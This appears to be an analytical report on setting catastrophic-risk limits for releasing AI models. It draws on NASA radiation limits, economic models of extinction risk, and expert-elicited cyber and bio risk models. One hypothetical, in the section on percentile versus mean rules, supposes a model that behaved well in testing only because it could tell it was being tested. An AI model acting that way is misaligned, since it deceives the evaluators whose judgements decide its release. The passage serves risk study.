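*The Economics of p(doom)* reaches far lower figures from a similar model. A planner chooses between ordinary growth of 1.75 percent a year and AI that brings much faster growth but might cause immediate extinction. With AI growth of 30 percent a year and a 3 percent annual discount rate, the highest extinction risk the planner would accept is about 1 in 87,000 at a risk aversion of 2. That limit rises to 0.28 percent at a risk aversion of 1.5 (misprinted in the paper as 0.0028 percent) and to 45 percent at 1. At 0.7,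 the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction.

At a risk aversion of 2, Jones gives a tolerable risk of 4.9 percent, more than 4,000 times the 1 in 87,000 in *The Economics of p(doom)*. The figures differ mainly because the two models assign different values to being alive. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, life stops being worth living only at bare subsistence, and the published results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that amount. At a risk aversion of 2, this makes a year of life worth about 47,000 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's model. Putting Jones's value into the paper's equations raises the tolerable risk to about 8 percent. Hardly anyone behaves as if a year of life were worth 47,000 years of consumption, so the stricter figure is weak support for a strict limit.

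Discounting also has a large effect. At a risk aversion of 1.5, the same planner would accept AI certain to kill everyone, as long as it did so at least 196 years after taking over. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, everything after that date counts for less than 0.3 percent of the total. A developer that uses such a model has largely decided to ignore future generations before entering any facts about AI.

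### Whether faster progress makes extinction less likely

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, question whether safety and speed conflict at all. In their model, technology makes people richer and also raises the yearly risk of extinction, but society can give up some consumption to reduce that risk:

**yearly risk = constant × A^α × x^β**

Here A is the level of technology and x is the share of possible consumption that people keep. In the worked example α is 1 and β is 2, so doubling the level of technology doubles the risk, while giving up half of consumption cuts the risk by three quarters. Poor societies keep all of their possible consumption, but as they grow richer they gain less from extra consumption and spend more on safety, so the risk rises for a time and then falls.

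The example assumes a present risk of 0.1 percent a year, taken from earlier work on climate economics. In the example, humanity has about a 65 percent chance of never suffering such a catastrophe. Jumping ahead ten years raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, because humanity spends less time in the dangerous period.

This result offers little support for releasing a risky model early. It assumes that safety technologies speed up along with dangerous ones, that society responds sensibly, and that the danger comes from living with a technology. If the danger comes from introducing the technology instead, Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that faster progress can raise or lower the total risk. Releasing an untried AI model looks more like this case.

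### Counting only people alive today

The most permissive figure comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares AI development to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligent AI could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. Launching it immediately, with a probability x of killing everyone, increases their life expectancy if:

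**(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < 97 percent**

If AI added only 20 years of life, the break-even risk would be 33 percent. Both figures compare launching now with never launching. When waiting is possible, Bostrom often recommends a delay. If the risk starts at 20 percent and safety research cuts it by a tenth each year, the best delay is about eight months. Discounting the future at 3 percent lengthens that to 2.6 years.

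The online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* warns that an overall judgement would have to consider other important factors. The largest is future generations, whom the calculation leaves out. An extra 1,360 years for each of 8 billion people comes to about 10¹³ years of life. Kent's modest estimate of humanity's future, 10 billion people for a billion years, comes to 10¹⁹. If later generations would get the same medicine by a slower and safer route, counting them lowers the break-even risk from 97 percent to about 1 in a million.

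That condition is essential. Jones finds that if AI is the only way to halve the death rate, giving more weight to future generations raises the tolerable risk above 90 percent, because those generations would live longer too. The dispute therefore depends partly on whether there is a safer way to get the same benefits.

Sometimes the benefit of building AI is keeping a rival from building it first. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models rival countries, each of which does best to pause once the risk of catastrophe passes a threshold that depends on how far apart the countries are in capability. In some cases both would prefer to pause together, but each fears being the only one to stop. A company that cites a rival to justify a higher limit should therefore say whether it would accept a lower one if the rival did the same.

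### Limits on harm and bargains over benefits

The figures are far apart. Some are yearly and others apply to a single decision, but that difference is small compared with the gaps between the figures.

| Basis | Tolerated risk of extinction | Unit |
|---|---:|---|
| Kent, counting future lives | 10⁻²² | Year |
| Kent, counting present lives only | 10⁻¹⁵ | Year |
| Dam guideline, extended to 8 billion deaths | 10⁻¹³ | Year |
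| Asteroid test | 10⁻⁹ | Year |
| Compton's reported limit | 0.0003% | One project |
| *The Economics of p(doom)*, risk aversion of 2 | 0.001% | One decision |
| Jones, risk aversion of 2 | 4.9% | One decision |
| Jones, risk aversion of about 1 | 35% | One decision |
| Bostrom, people alive today | 97% | One decision |

The first three rows are based on how much harm society lets an activity impose on bystanders. The last four are based on what a gain would be worth to a planner, or to an average person, who could accept the gamble for everyone. Better data about AI would not close the gap between the two groups of figures, because they measure different things. The limits on harm are the better guide for a company imposing a risk on people who have not agreed to it.

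### From humanity's choice to a single release

Even a developer that prefers the economic models cannot apply their results directly to a release, because Jones's figures compare having AI with never having it, not with releasing it later. Jones mentions delay as an option but does not calculate its value. Under the same equations, with a risk aversion of 2, a one-year delay harms society about as much as a 0.2 percent risk of extinction, or a 0.6 percent risk if AI would also halve the death rate. Waiting a year is therefore worthwhile if it would reduce the risk by more than that. A company that cited Jones's 4.9 percent to defend an immediate release would overstate the acceptable risk by a factor of about 25.

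Even when a risk is within the limit, there is still reason to reduce it further. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, estimates that avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person. In most of the paper's scenarios, this would justify spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year on reducing the danger from AI, even if future generations are given no value.

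For disasters short of extinction, a developer could use a line like the one for dams. For an event that kills 1,000 people, the limit on that line is a 1 in a million chance per year, the same as the American limit on large radioactive releases. Each tenfold increase in deaths would divide the limit by ten, so the limit for an event that kills a million people would be 1 in a billion per year.

At 8 billion deaths, the limit would be 1 in 8 trillion, and no amount of testing could show that a model met it. The developer would need an argument like Bethe's, based on how the system works, that it could not cause extinction. Without such an argument, the developer should either hold the model back or say publicly that it is exceeding the limit, by how much, and for what benefit.

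## Deciding how certain the developer must be

An honest estimate of catastrophic risk is a range, so a developer must say which point in the range has to fall below its limit. The evidence about a model might fit any risk from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100. NASA used an upper percentile until 2022 and has used the mean since then. A developer that uses only one of these rules, whichever it is, could release an AI model that fails the other.

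### How NASA calculated its confidence level

The NCRP had warned NASA that its methods for low Earth orbit were not accurate enough for long exposure to cosmic rays. NASA still had missions to plan, so, as Cucinotta recounts, it extended to space radiation an NCRP method for calculating how wrong a risk estimate might be.

Cucinotta, Kim and Ren, in *Evaluating Shielding Effectiveness for Reducing Space Radiation Cancer Risks*, describe how the calculation worked:

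1. Analysts give every uncertain input a probability distribution, which sets out the values it might take and how likely each one is.
2. A computer draws one value at random from each distribution and calculates the astronaut's REID from that set of values.
3. The computer repeats this about 100,000 times, with new random values each time.
4. Analysts sort the results and read off the percentile they need. In 100,000 trials, the 97.5th percentile, which NASA's rule required, is the value that 97,500 of the results fall below.

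Statisticians call this a Monte Carlo simulation. Chappell, Elgart and Shavers, in *Sensitivity analysis of the NASA Space Cancer Risk Model*, describe the same technique. These were some of the distributions in the shielding study:

| Uncertain input | Values the analysts allowed |
|---|---|
| Doses that atomic bomb survivors received | A correction centred on 0.84, with a standard deviation of 0.11 |
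| Statistical error in the survivors' cancer risk | A factor centred on 1, with a standard deviation of 0.15 |
| Cancer deaths wrongly recorded | A factor centred on 1.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05 |
| Lower risk when a dose arrives slowly | Division by a number from 1 to 5, most likely 2 |
| Greatest harmfulness of heavy nuclei, compared with gamma rays | About 30, typically higher or lower by a factor of 1.8 |

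The standard deviation measures spread. In a bell-shaped distribution, about two thirds of the values lie within one standard deviation of the centre.

The last row matters most. Measurements of the harm from heavy particles in mice and cells often differed from the value NASA assumed by a factor of two or three, in either direction. The physics of the radiation contributed much less uncertainty.

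The model multiplies most of these inputs together, so the results form a lognormal distribution. In such a distribution, a risk three times the middle value is about as likely as a risk one third of that value. The range therefore extends much further above the middle value than below it. For missions to the Moon and Mars, the upper figure was about four times the central estimate.

### What the 95 percent left out

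NASA's distributions came from expert judgement rather than repeated measurements, so the confidence level described how sure the analysts were, given the uncertainties they had chosen to include.

The NCRP's method included an allowance for "unknown uncertainties", meaning errors that nobody had identified. Cucinotta, Kim and Ren left it out, and they list this omission among the reasons their uncertainty range was narrower than in NASA's earlier work. Other reasons were real improvements, such as accounting for deaths from other causes. The narrower range significantly increased the number of days an astronaut could spend in deep space within the limit. Some of that increase may have come from leaving out a source of uncertainty rather than reducing it.

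The model behind the 600 mSv limit had gaps too. The National Academies list several questions it did not cover:

- whether space radiation causes deadlier tumours than gamma rays do
- whether radiation in one organ can cause cancer in another
- how well results from animals apply to people
- how radiation combines with the other stresses of spaceflight

The equations may be wrong, as well as the inputs. When analysts tried other models of how radiation causes cancer, the range extended substantially higher. Simonsen and Slaba responded in *How certain are we?* by running competing models together, as weather forecasters do. Slaba, Werneth and colleagues (2026) have since used this approach in *NASA Space Cancer Risk Model 2025* to estimate how harmful each type of particle is.

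An AI developer could make the same omission more easily because it has less evidence that would reveal the mistake. If its analysts consider only the model failures they already understand, their range will be narrow and its upper percentile reassuringly low. The developer should publish a list of what its range leaves out, and include an explicit probability that its whole analysis is wrong.

### A lunar mission at the edge of the limit

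The required certainty made a large difference in one published example. *Cancer risk from exposure to galactic cosmic rays* (Cucinotta and Durante, 2006) estimated the risk for a woman aged 40 on a 180-day mission to the Moon, assuming thin aluminium shielding and a quiet sun, which lets in the most cosmic rays. Her dose would be 170 mSv. The central estimate of her risk was 0.82 percent, with a 95 percent range of 0.24 to 3.0 percent.

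The top of that range is the 97.5th percentile, so she only just met NASA's 3 percent limit, even though her central estimate was little more than a quarter of it. A man of the same age had a central estimate of 0.68 percent and an upper figure of 2.4 percent, so he could have received somewhat more radiation before reaching the limit. These figures date from 2006, and NASA has revised its model since.

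The range is close to lognormal, which makes it possible to work out roughly what other rules would have allowed. The calculations below assume that risk rises in proportion to the time spent on the mission:

| What must stay below 3 percent | Her risk on a 180-day mission | Longest mission allowed |
|---|---:|---:|
| 97.5th percentile | 3.0% | 180 days |
| 95th percentile | 2.4% | About 220 days |
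| Mean | 1.0% | About 530 days |

The two readings of "95 percent confidence" give limits on the astronaut's time in space that differ by about 40 days. Switching to the mean almost triples the time she could spend there, although the evidence about radiation hasn't changed.

### The 1 percent working limit

NASA's mission planners could judge whether an astronaut was likely to meet the limit without running a full simulation. If the upper figure is usually about three times the mean, a mean of 1 percent corresponds to an upper figure of about 3 percent, which explains NASA's "administrative limit" of 1 percent REID. The National Academies report that many astronauts who flew on the International Space Station or the Russian station Mir had a REID approaching 1 percent, so the administrative limit could affect astronauts' careers.

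This shortcut depends on the ratio of the upper figure to the central estimate, which varies with the type of radiation. In the shielding study, Cucinotta, Kim and Ren suggested a ratio of about 4 for cosmic rays and 2.5 for bursts of particles from the sun, whose effects are less uncertain. To keep the upper figure at 3 percent, the central estimate would have to stay below 0.75 percent for cosmic rays and 1.2 percent for solar particles. A single working limit between those values would be too loose for cosmic rays and too strict for solar particles.

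An AI developer could also use a working limit for routine decisions, such as small updates to a model it has already assessed. It should recalculate the margin whenever it releases a new kind of model, because the risk estimate for an unfamiliar system will probably have a wider range.

### The 2021 dispute over the mean

Before proposing to replace the upper percentile with the mean, NASA also considered the median and the 75th and 95th percentiles. The National Academies endorsed the mean, largely because it is more stable. Analysts know little about the upper end of the range, so better data or a better model could shift the 97.5th percentile a lot but barely change the mean. A limit that changes with each new model makes it hard to plan missions or to tell astronauts how much of their careers remains.

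The committee also thought the mean was easier for a wide audience to understand and could be a better basis for decisions. It still wanted NASA to show astronauts the whole range, including the unlikely high values.

Cucinotta and colleagues objected that assessing uncertainty protects astronauts when scientists revise their estimates. Later versions of the model suggest that the risk at 600 mSv could be much higher than 3 percent for a 35-year-old woman. The margin in the old rule could cover part of such an increase, but under the new rule, an astronaut who has already received an irreversible dose of 600 mSv may turn out to have exceeded the intended risk.

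The old margin also covered harms that the cancer model left out. According to the National Academies, NASA chose the 97.5th percentile partly to allow for unknown risks other than cancer, such as heart disease. NASA has separate standards for those risks, but the switch to the mean removed this extra protection.

The other main objection is that the mean rule weakens the incentive for research. Cucinotta and colleagues argue that measuring uncertainty gives an agency a reason to reduce it. Suppose that, in the lunar example, new experiments confirmed the central estimate of 0.82 percent but halved the spread on a logarithmic scale, so that the upper figure was 1.9 times the central estimate instead of 3.7 times. Under the old rule, the longest permitted mission would rise from 180 days to about 340. Under the mean rule, it would rise from about 530 days to about 620, a gain of only 18 percent.

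Research might also reveal a higher risk than expected. An agency can expect more experiments to narrow the range of its estimate but not to lower the mean, which already averages over everything the experiments could find. An agency whose mean is comfortably below the limit therefore has little to gain from more research and something to lose.

The critics are right that the change weakened protection. The committee acknowledged that using the mean accepted a higher risk, and that this seemed to conflict with NASA's duty to keep exposures as low as reasonably achievable. But NASA could have adopted the mean without giving up the margin. The committee pointed out that a mean limit of 1 percent would have been more protective than the old standard. NASA instead kept the 3 percent figure and applied it to the mean. SpaceNews reported that NASA had measured the new limit "to a different standard",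 but anyone who saw only the percentage would have thought nothing had changed.

### When the mean passes and the percentile fails

The same choice matters more for AI because the range of plausible risks is likely to be much wider. Suppose a developer's median estimate of its new model's risk is 0.1 percent, meaning it thinks the true risk is as likely to be above that figure as below it, and the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. If this uncertainty follows a lognormal distribution with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, there is about a two in three chance that the true risk lies between 0.01 and 1 percent.

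The 97.5th percentile is 1.96 standard deviations above the median:

**0.1% × 10^1.96 ≈ 9.1%**

The mean is about 1.2 percent, if any value above 100 percent counts as 100 percent. It is twelve times the median because a risk of 10 percent raises the average far more than a risk of 0.001 percent lowers it.

If the developer borrowed NASA's 3 percent limit, purely for comparison, NASA's present rule would allow the release because the mean is 1.2 percent, but the old rule would forbid it because the upper percentile is three times the limit. The developer estimates a 7 percent chance that the true risk is above 3 percent.

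The result depends heavily on the spread. Each row below has the same median of 0.1 percent:

| Standard deviation | Mean | 97.5th percentile | Result at a 3% limit |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Half an order of magnitude | 0.19% | 0.95% | Passes both rules |
| One order of magnitude | 1.2% | 9.1% | Passes on the mean only |
| One and a half orders of magnitude | 5.1% | 87% | Fails both rules |

A company could truthfully call 0.1 percent its "best estimate" in all three cases. The phrase could mean either the median or the mean. The difference matters a great deal here but little for NASA, because the mean in the lunar example is only about a quarter higher than the median.

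The wide range also weakens the argument that the mean is stable. The highest 2.5 percent of the distribution contributes about a tenth of the mean in the lunar example, but 57 percent in the AI example with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. In the AI case, the mean depends mostly on the part of the range that the developer understands least. A developer can't cite the National Academies' argument for the mean unless its uncertainty is about as narrow as NASA's.

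### When the percentile passes and the mean fails

The opposite disagreement is more dangerous. Suppose a developer is 99 percent sure that its argument for the model's safety is sound, in which case the risk of catastrophe is 0.01 percent. But there is a 1 percent chance that the argument contains a serious mistake, in which case the risk is 50 percent. For example, the model may have behaved well in testing because it could tell that it was being tested.

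The 97.5th percentile is 0.01 percent, because 99 percent of the distribution sits at that value. Even a developer that required 99 percent confidence would see a risk of 0.01 percent. The mean is much higher:

**(99% × 0.01%) + (1% × 50%) ≈ 0.51%**

If the limit were 0.1 percent, the model would pass the percentile rule with a tenfold margin, but its mean risk would be five times the limit. Almost all that mean risk comes from the 1 percent of cases above the percentile. The percentile would be the same whether the risk in those cases was 5 percent or 100 percent.

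For a single release, the mean of the developer's risk estimates is its overall probability of catastrophe. If a company thinks a model is equally likely to have a risk of zero or 2 percent, it should put the probability of catastrophe at 1 percent, even though it doesn't know which figure is right. NASA treats crew losses the same way, and its 1 in 270 limit for trips to the space station applied to the mean.

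The old radiation rule also ignored how high the values above the 97.5th percentile were, but this mattered less because the lunar range rises smoothly and most of those values are only a few times higher than the limit. An AI model's risk may not rise so smoothly. The danger could be very small if the developer has correctly understood how the model behaves, but several safeguards could fail together if the developer has misunderstood something basic.

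### How much risk a confidence level can hide

A developer can calculate the highest overall risk that a percentile rule permits from the rule's limit, r, and the confidence it requires, C. The developer assigns probability C to the true risk being no higher than r. With the remaining probability, 1 − C, the risk could be anything up to 100 percent.

The overall probability of catastrophe, P, is the average across the two cases. The first contributes at most C × r. The second contributes at most (1 − C) × 1, since no risk can exceed certainty. Therefore:

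**P ≤ C·r + (1 − C)**

For NASA's old rule, r is 3 percent and C is 97.5 percent:

**(0.975 × 0.03) + 0.025 ≈ 0.054**

A rule that appears to cap the risk at 3 percent can therefore allow an overall risk of up to 5.4 percent. The astronauts were never close to this worst case, since the woman in the lunar example had a mean risk of about 1 percent. An AI developer would need evidence before assuming that its own model is also far from the worst case.

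Lowering the limit without raising the confidence helps less than one might expect:

| Limit | Confidence | Highest possible overall risk |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 3% | 97.5% | 5.4% |
| 0.1% | 97.5% | 2.6% |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 0.2% |
| 0.01% | 99.95% | 0.06% |

The limit is 30 times stricter in the second row than in the first, but the overall risk only halves. This is because the 2.5 percent of doubt remains, however strict the limit on the other 97.5 percent is.

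To guarantee an overall risk below 0.1 percent in this way, a developer would need more than 99.9 percent confidence, however low it set r. If r were itself 0.1 percent, the developer would need complete certainty. Few people can justify being 99.9 percent sure of a judgement about a new technology, let alone show that they would be wrong less than once in 1,000 such judgements.

The problem is worse for extinction, where only an argument like Bethe's could meet a limit of 1 in 8 trillion. People make mistakes in arguments far more often than that. Such an argument could therefore put the upper percentile at zero and still leave the overall risk well above the limit, because the argument might be wrong.

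The bound also points to a second way of reducing risk. It assumes that catastrophe is certain whenever the developer is wrong, and a developer may be able to prevent that. If m is the highest risk in the cases where its main safety argument fails, the bound becomes:

**P ≤ C·r + (1 − C)·m**

In the example above, r is 0.01 percent, C is 99 percent and m is 50 percent, which gives the mean risk of 0.51 percent. Suppose the developer added safeguards that did not depend on its main argument, such as releasing the model to a few users first and keeping the ability to shut it down. If these reduced m to 5 percent, the mean risk would fall to about 0.06 percent, and the model would meet a limit of 0.1 percent. The 97.5th percentile would still be 0.01 percent, so a developer that looked only at the percentile would see no benefit from the new safeguards.

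### Stating both figures

A developer should set one limit for the mean and another for an upper percentile, and release a model only if it meets both. The mean limit caps the overall probability of catastrophe and forces the developer to count unlikely but severe failures. The percentile limit provides a margin in case the estimates are poor, and gives the developer a reason to learn more before releasing a model it barely understands.

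The limit on the 97.5th percentile has no effect unless it is fairly close to the limit on the mean. If the 97.5th percentile is q, there is at least a 2.5 percent chance that the risk is q or higher, so the mean must be at least 2.5 percent of q. The 97.5th percentile can therefore never be more than 40 times the mean, or about seven times for a lognormal range of small risks. If a developer capped the mean at 0.1 percent and the 97.5th percentile at 5 percent, the second cap would add nothing, because any model that broke it would also break the first.

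NASA used to have a working limit of 1 percent and a formal limit of 3 percent, which suggests a ratio of three. A developer might therefore promise, "Our mean estimate of the probability that this release causes a catastrophe will not exceed 0.1 percent, and the 97.5th percentile of our estimates will not exceed 0.3 percent." These figures are again placeholders, and the definition of a catastrophe and the period would come from the fuller promise given earlier.

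The developer can also use the two limits to decide what to do when a model fails. A model with a median risk of 0.007 percent and a standard deviation of one order of magnitude has a mean risk of just under 0.1 percent, so it passes the first limit, but its 97.5th percentile is about 0.64 percent, twice the second limit. More testing might be enough for the model to pass. If the tests confirmed the median and halved the standard deviation, the 97.5th percentile would fall to about 0.07 percent and the developer could release the model unchanged. The tests might instead show that the risk was higher, in which case the second limit would have prevented a bad release.

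The model with the 1 percent chance of a serious mistake passes the limit on the percentile but fails the limit on the mean. The developer would have to find evidence that rules out the mistake, or add safeguards that work even if the mistake is real.

Neither limit can protect the public from a developer that leaves out the worst cases. If the company in that example deleted the 1 percent scenario from its analysis, its mean would fall from 0.51 to 0.01 percent and it would pass both limits, though the model would be just as dangerous. A developer should therefore publish the main scenarios behind the two figures along with the figures themselves, the probability it gave to each scenario and its evidence for those probabilities. Outsiders could then question a company that had put the chance of a basic mistake at zero.

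## Estimating the risk and turning the limit into something measurable

A limit on the probability of catastrophe is useful only if the developer can estimate that probability and tell, from day to day, whether a model is within the limit. NASA could do both because it estimated cancer risk from human data, then converted the result into a dose that instruments can record. AI developers have much weaker evidence for their estimates, and their measurements are less closely tied to the harm.

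### What the estimates rest on

NASA's estimate starts with data on about 86,000 atomic bomb survivors whom researchers have followed for decades. By comparing survivors who received high doses with those who received low doses, they can calculate how many extra cancer deaths each sievert causes.

The estimate is weakest where it extrapolates from a single burst of mostly gamma rays from an atomic bomb in Japan to months of cosmic rays in space. NASA's newer ensemble model combines competing ways of making this extrapolation, so disagreement between them widens the range of estimated risk. But every version still starts from deaths that researchers have counted.

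*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) points out that some catastrophic AI risks, such as losing control of an AI system, are unprecedented by definition, so early estimates have to rely heavily on expert judgement. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also uses expert judgement to estimate the risks of power plants, but its experts can draw on decades of reactor operation.

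AI experts disagree widely about the risk. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports estimates from 1,321 AI researchers, with a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. The middle 90 percent of estimates ranged from 0 to 70 percent, so a developer could find support in this group for almost any figure.

AI models gave more consistent answers to the same question. Their mean estimate was 10.2 percent, and the middle 90 percent of estimates fell between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. They may agree only because they learned from much of the same writing. The typical estimate rose from 7.0 percent for the cheapest models to 13.2 percent for the most expensive, so a developer that consulted AI models instead of people could nearly halve its estimate by choosing the cheapest ones.

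Asking about narrower risks doesn't remove the difficulty. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts put the chance of catastrophic harm within five years at 10 percent or more for 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk. If those 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 85 percent. Either the experts expected the risks to overlap heavily, or they thought a catastrophe was very likely. The definition of catastrophic harm may also have raised the estimates, since it included losses above $100 billion as well as events that kill more than a million people.

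None of these answers is about a particular model, so none can tell a developer whether to release one.

### How a quantitative AI risk model works

The alternative is to divide a catastrophe into steps that experts can judge separately. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out a way of doing this that borrows from nuclear power and other hazardous industries. It has six steps:

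1. Choose scenarios, each of which combines an attacker, a target and a method. For cyberattacks, the standard lists produce 560 combinations, so the modellers keep only a small representative set.
2. Divide each scenario into four quantities: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does.
3. Estimate those quantities for attackers who make little or no use of AI, from incident records and past cases.
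4. Choose tests that show what an AI model can do, such as a set of hacking tasks ranked by difficulty.
5. Ask experts how each quantity would change if attackers had a model that could reliably solve every task up to a given difficulty.
6. Combine the answers in a Monte Carlo simulation, the same technique that NASA uses, to produce a range for the total risk.

The expected harm in a year is the product of the four quantities:

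**yearly harm = attackers × attempts × chance of success × damage**

When an attack has several stages that must all work, its chance of success is the product of each stage's chance of working, given that the earlier stages worked. If attackers have two independent routes to the same goal, with chances a and b of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b).

Suppose 100 criminal groups each attempt two attacks a year. Each attempt has a 50 percent chance of getting into a network, then a 20 percent chance of spreading through it, then a 10 percent chance of extorting the owner. An attempt therefore has a 1 percent chance of success, and at $1 million per success the expected harm is $2 million a year. Now suppose AI raises the number of groups to 120, the attempts per group to three, the chance of getting in to 60 percent and the chance of spreading to 30 percent. No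 figure rises by more than half, but the expected harm more than triples, to about $6.5 million a year. A developer that tested each ability separately could easily miss the combined increase.

Most of the effort goes into the fifth step. For every quantity and every level of difficulty, each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they are that the true value lies between those two. The experts answer alone, discuss their reasons as a group, and then answer again. Each run of the simulation takes all its values from one expert, because someone who expects AI to attract many new attackers may also expect their attacks to succeed more often.

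The model's output can take the same form as a risk threshold. For example, it might be a 4 percent chance that a certain kind of attack causes more than $1 billion of damage in a year, which a developer could compare directly with its limit.

### What the models show about cyberattacks

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. They measured AI ability with two sets of test tasks, Cybench and BountyBench. The best model they considered could solve 55 percent of the hacking-competition problems in Cybench, and the best result on BountyBench was 12.5 percent.

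In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated risk was higher when attackers used the best AI then available. It rose further with a hypothetical model that could solve every task. In some scenarios the increase came mainly from AI attracting more attackers, while in others it came from AI making their attacks more likely to succeed or more damaging.

The estimated risk fell in the other two scenarios, espionage by top state hackers and ransomware attacks on large companies. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the possibility that unreliable AI tools might slow skilled attackers down, and partly to a flaw in how they made the estimates. Nine human experts had assessed only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, which took up to 50 sets of estimates from each expert. For the others, the team had an AI model play five different cybersecurity specialists. These simulated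 experts sometimes gave much narrower ranges than the baseline had, which cut off the high values and lowered the average.

On the scenario that both groups assessed, the simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6 percent of the human experts' on average. Their estimates of quantities without an upper bound, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 percent lower. Because these gaps multiplied, the two groups' estimates of the increase in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten.

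Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, used a similar model to put a dollar figure on the risk of releasing an AI model. They started with an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year. They based the AI model's ability on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, from April 2026, completed the whole attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 2 of 10. No AI model released before 2026 had finished it.

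On these assumptions, giving the public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add about $67.9 billion of harm a year. The comparison figure was $1 billion, which comes from an American legal definition of catastrophe. To keep the added harm below that figure, safeguards would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5 percent (1 ÷ 67.9) of what the public would otherwise have.

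The $67.9 billion estimate is far less certain than it looks. The $500 billion starting point could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion, which alone puts the estimate between about $14 billion and $136 billion. Anterola and colleagues chose most of the other inputs themselves for illustration, and they did not run a simulation to combine the uncertainties. They also left out the help that AI gives defenders. About 73 percent of the total comes from phishing, email fraud and common malware, where that help may be greatest. But removing this share would still leave about $18 billion, so their conclusion about unrestricted public access holds under most changes to the inputs.

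The total, though, adds up a great many crimes, most of them small, while the legal figure of $1 billion refers to a single incident. The total is therefore not an estimate of catastrophe, and a developer with a limit on mass deaths could not use it.

For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to produce a numerical estimate. Most tests measure whether a model can help with planning and scientific information. The later stages depend on materials and hands-on laboratory skill, and researchers have no agreed way to test how much AI helps with them. This gap can make a model look safer than it is. If an attacker has a 20 percent chance of getting the science right and a 1 percent chance of completing everything after that, the overall chance is 0.2 percent. A model that raises the first figure to 80 percent would raise the overall chance to 0.8 percent, which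 is still below 1 percent but four times as high.

### Objections to the models and their authors' replies

Quantitative risk assessment is often criticized for taking too much time. Murray and colleagues report that one scenario can take experts up to a month of part-time work, and a new AI model may be out before they have finished. They therefore link the estimates to test scores instead of to a named model, so that a developer can look up a new model's risk from its results. They also used simulated experts to save time, but these disagreed tenfold with human experts and so are a poor substitute so far.

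A more serious objection is that nobody can check the answers. Murray and colleagues reply that numbers at least make errors visible. If a model predicts that AI will multiply damage by ten and yearly losses stay flat, the model will need revising, whereas a prediction of a "significant" increase could fit almost any outcome. They also tested one of their expert reviewers by secretly falsifying 3 of the 12 probabilities sent for review, and the reviewer challenged all three.

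That reply works for cybercrime, which happens every day, but not for an event that has never happened. If a developer says that a release has a 0.1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and none follows, that outcome would have been almost as likely if the true risk were 1 percent.

The models can also miss routes to harm. Dividing an attack into small stages makes each one easier to judge, but attackers may do something that the modellers did not list. Risk analysts often include an allowance for unlisted routes, but Murray and colleagues set theirs to zero for simplicity. NASA's analysts similarly left out "unknown uncertainties". Murray and colleagues also favour scenarios based on attacks that have happened before. They defend this for forecasts covering the next 12 months because they expect new kinds of attack to be a small part of the total in that period, but new kinds of attack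 may account for most catastrophic harm.

They also concede a weakness that matters even more here, which is that the method probably underestimates total harm when a few extreme events cause most of it. Their ranges describe experts' uncertainty about the average harm, not the full spread of possible events. They recommend modelling extreme events separately.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* argues that a company has a reason to produce low risk estimates if it may release a model only when the estimated risk is low. It also argues that setting a threshold in advance makes it harder for a company to justify accepting whatever risk it finds. Both effects are plausible, and which is stronger probably depends on who makes the estimate.

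In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues suggest that confidence ranges and simulation allow high confidence in claims about total risk. The report on the nine scenarios advises against using its exact numbers for decisions, and this caution is better supported. Two estimates that differ by a factor of ten might put the same release at 0.03 percent and 0.3 percent, on opposite sides of a 0.1 percent limit. For now, the models are better at showing which safeguards would reduce the risk most than at estimating total risk, because an error that affects every option equally does not change their order.

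### From a percentage to a dose, and from a risk to a capability

NASA converted its 3 percent limit into 600 mSv by dividing it by the mean risk for a 35-year-old woman, about 5 percent per sievert. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung proposed a similar conversion for AI in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. A company would first decide what probability of harm it tolerates. It would then use risk models to find the capability level at which the risk would exceed that limit, and the safeguards that would bring it back down. Day-to-day decisions would depend mainly on the capability threshold, because evaluators can test capabilities more reliably than they can estimate risk.

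Suppose a developer tolerates a 0.1 percent yearly chance that its model contributes to a mass-casualty attack. Experts estimate the risk at 0.02 percent if the model can solve the third-hardest task in a set of tests, 0.06 percent if it can solve the second-hardest, and 0.4 percent if it can solve the hardest. The developer would set its capability threshold at the hardest task. A model that solved it would need safeguards that cut the risk by at least three quarters.

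The paper recommends that risk thresholds inform the choice of capability thresholds without determining it, and that companies rely on risk thresholds more as risk estimates improve. This caution is reasonable given the state of the estimates, but a company could use it as an excuse to ignore its risk threshold. If other considerations also helped set a capability threshold, the company should publish the level of risk it thinks that capability threshold allows, so that outsiders can tell whether the risk threshold had any influence.

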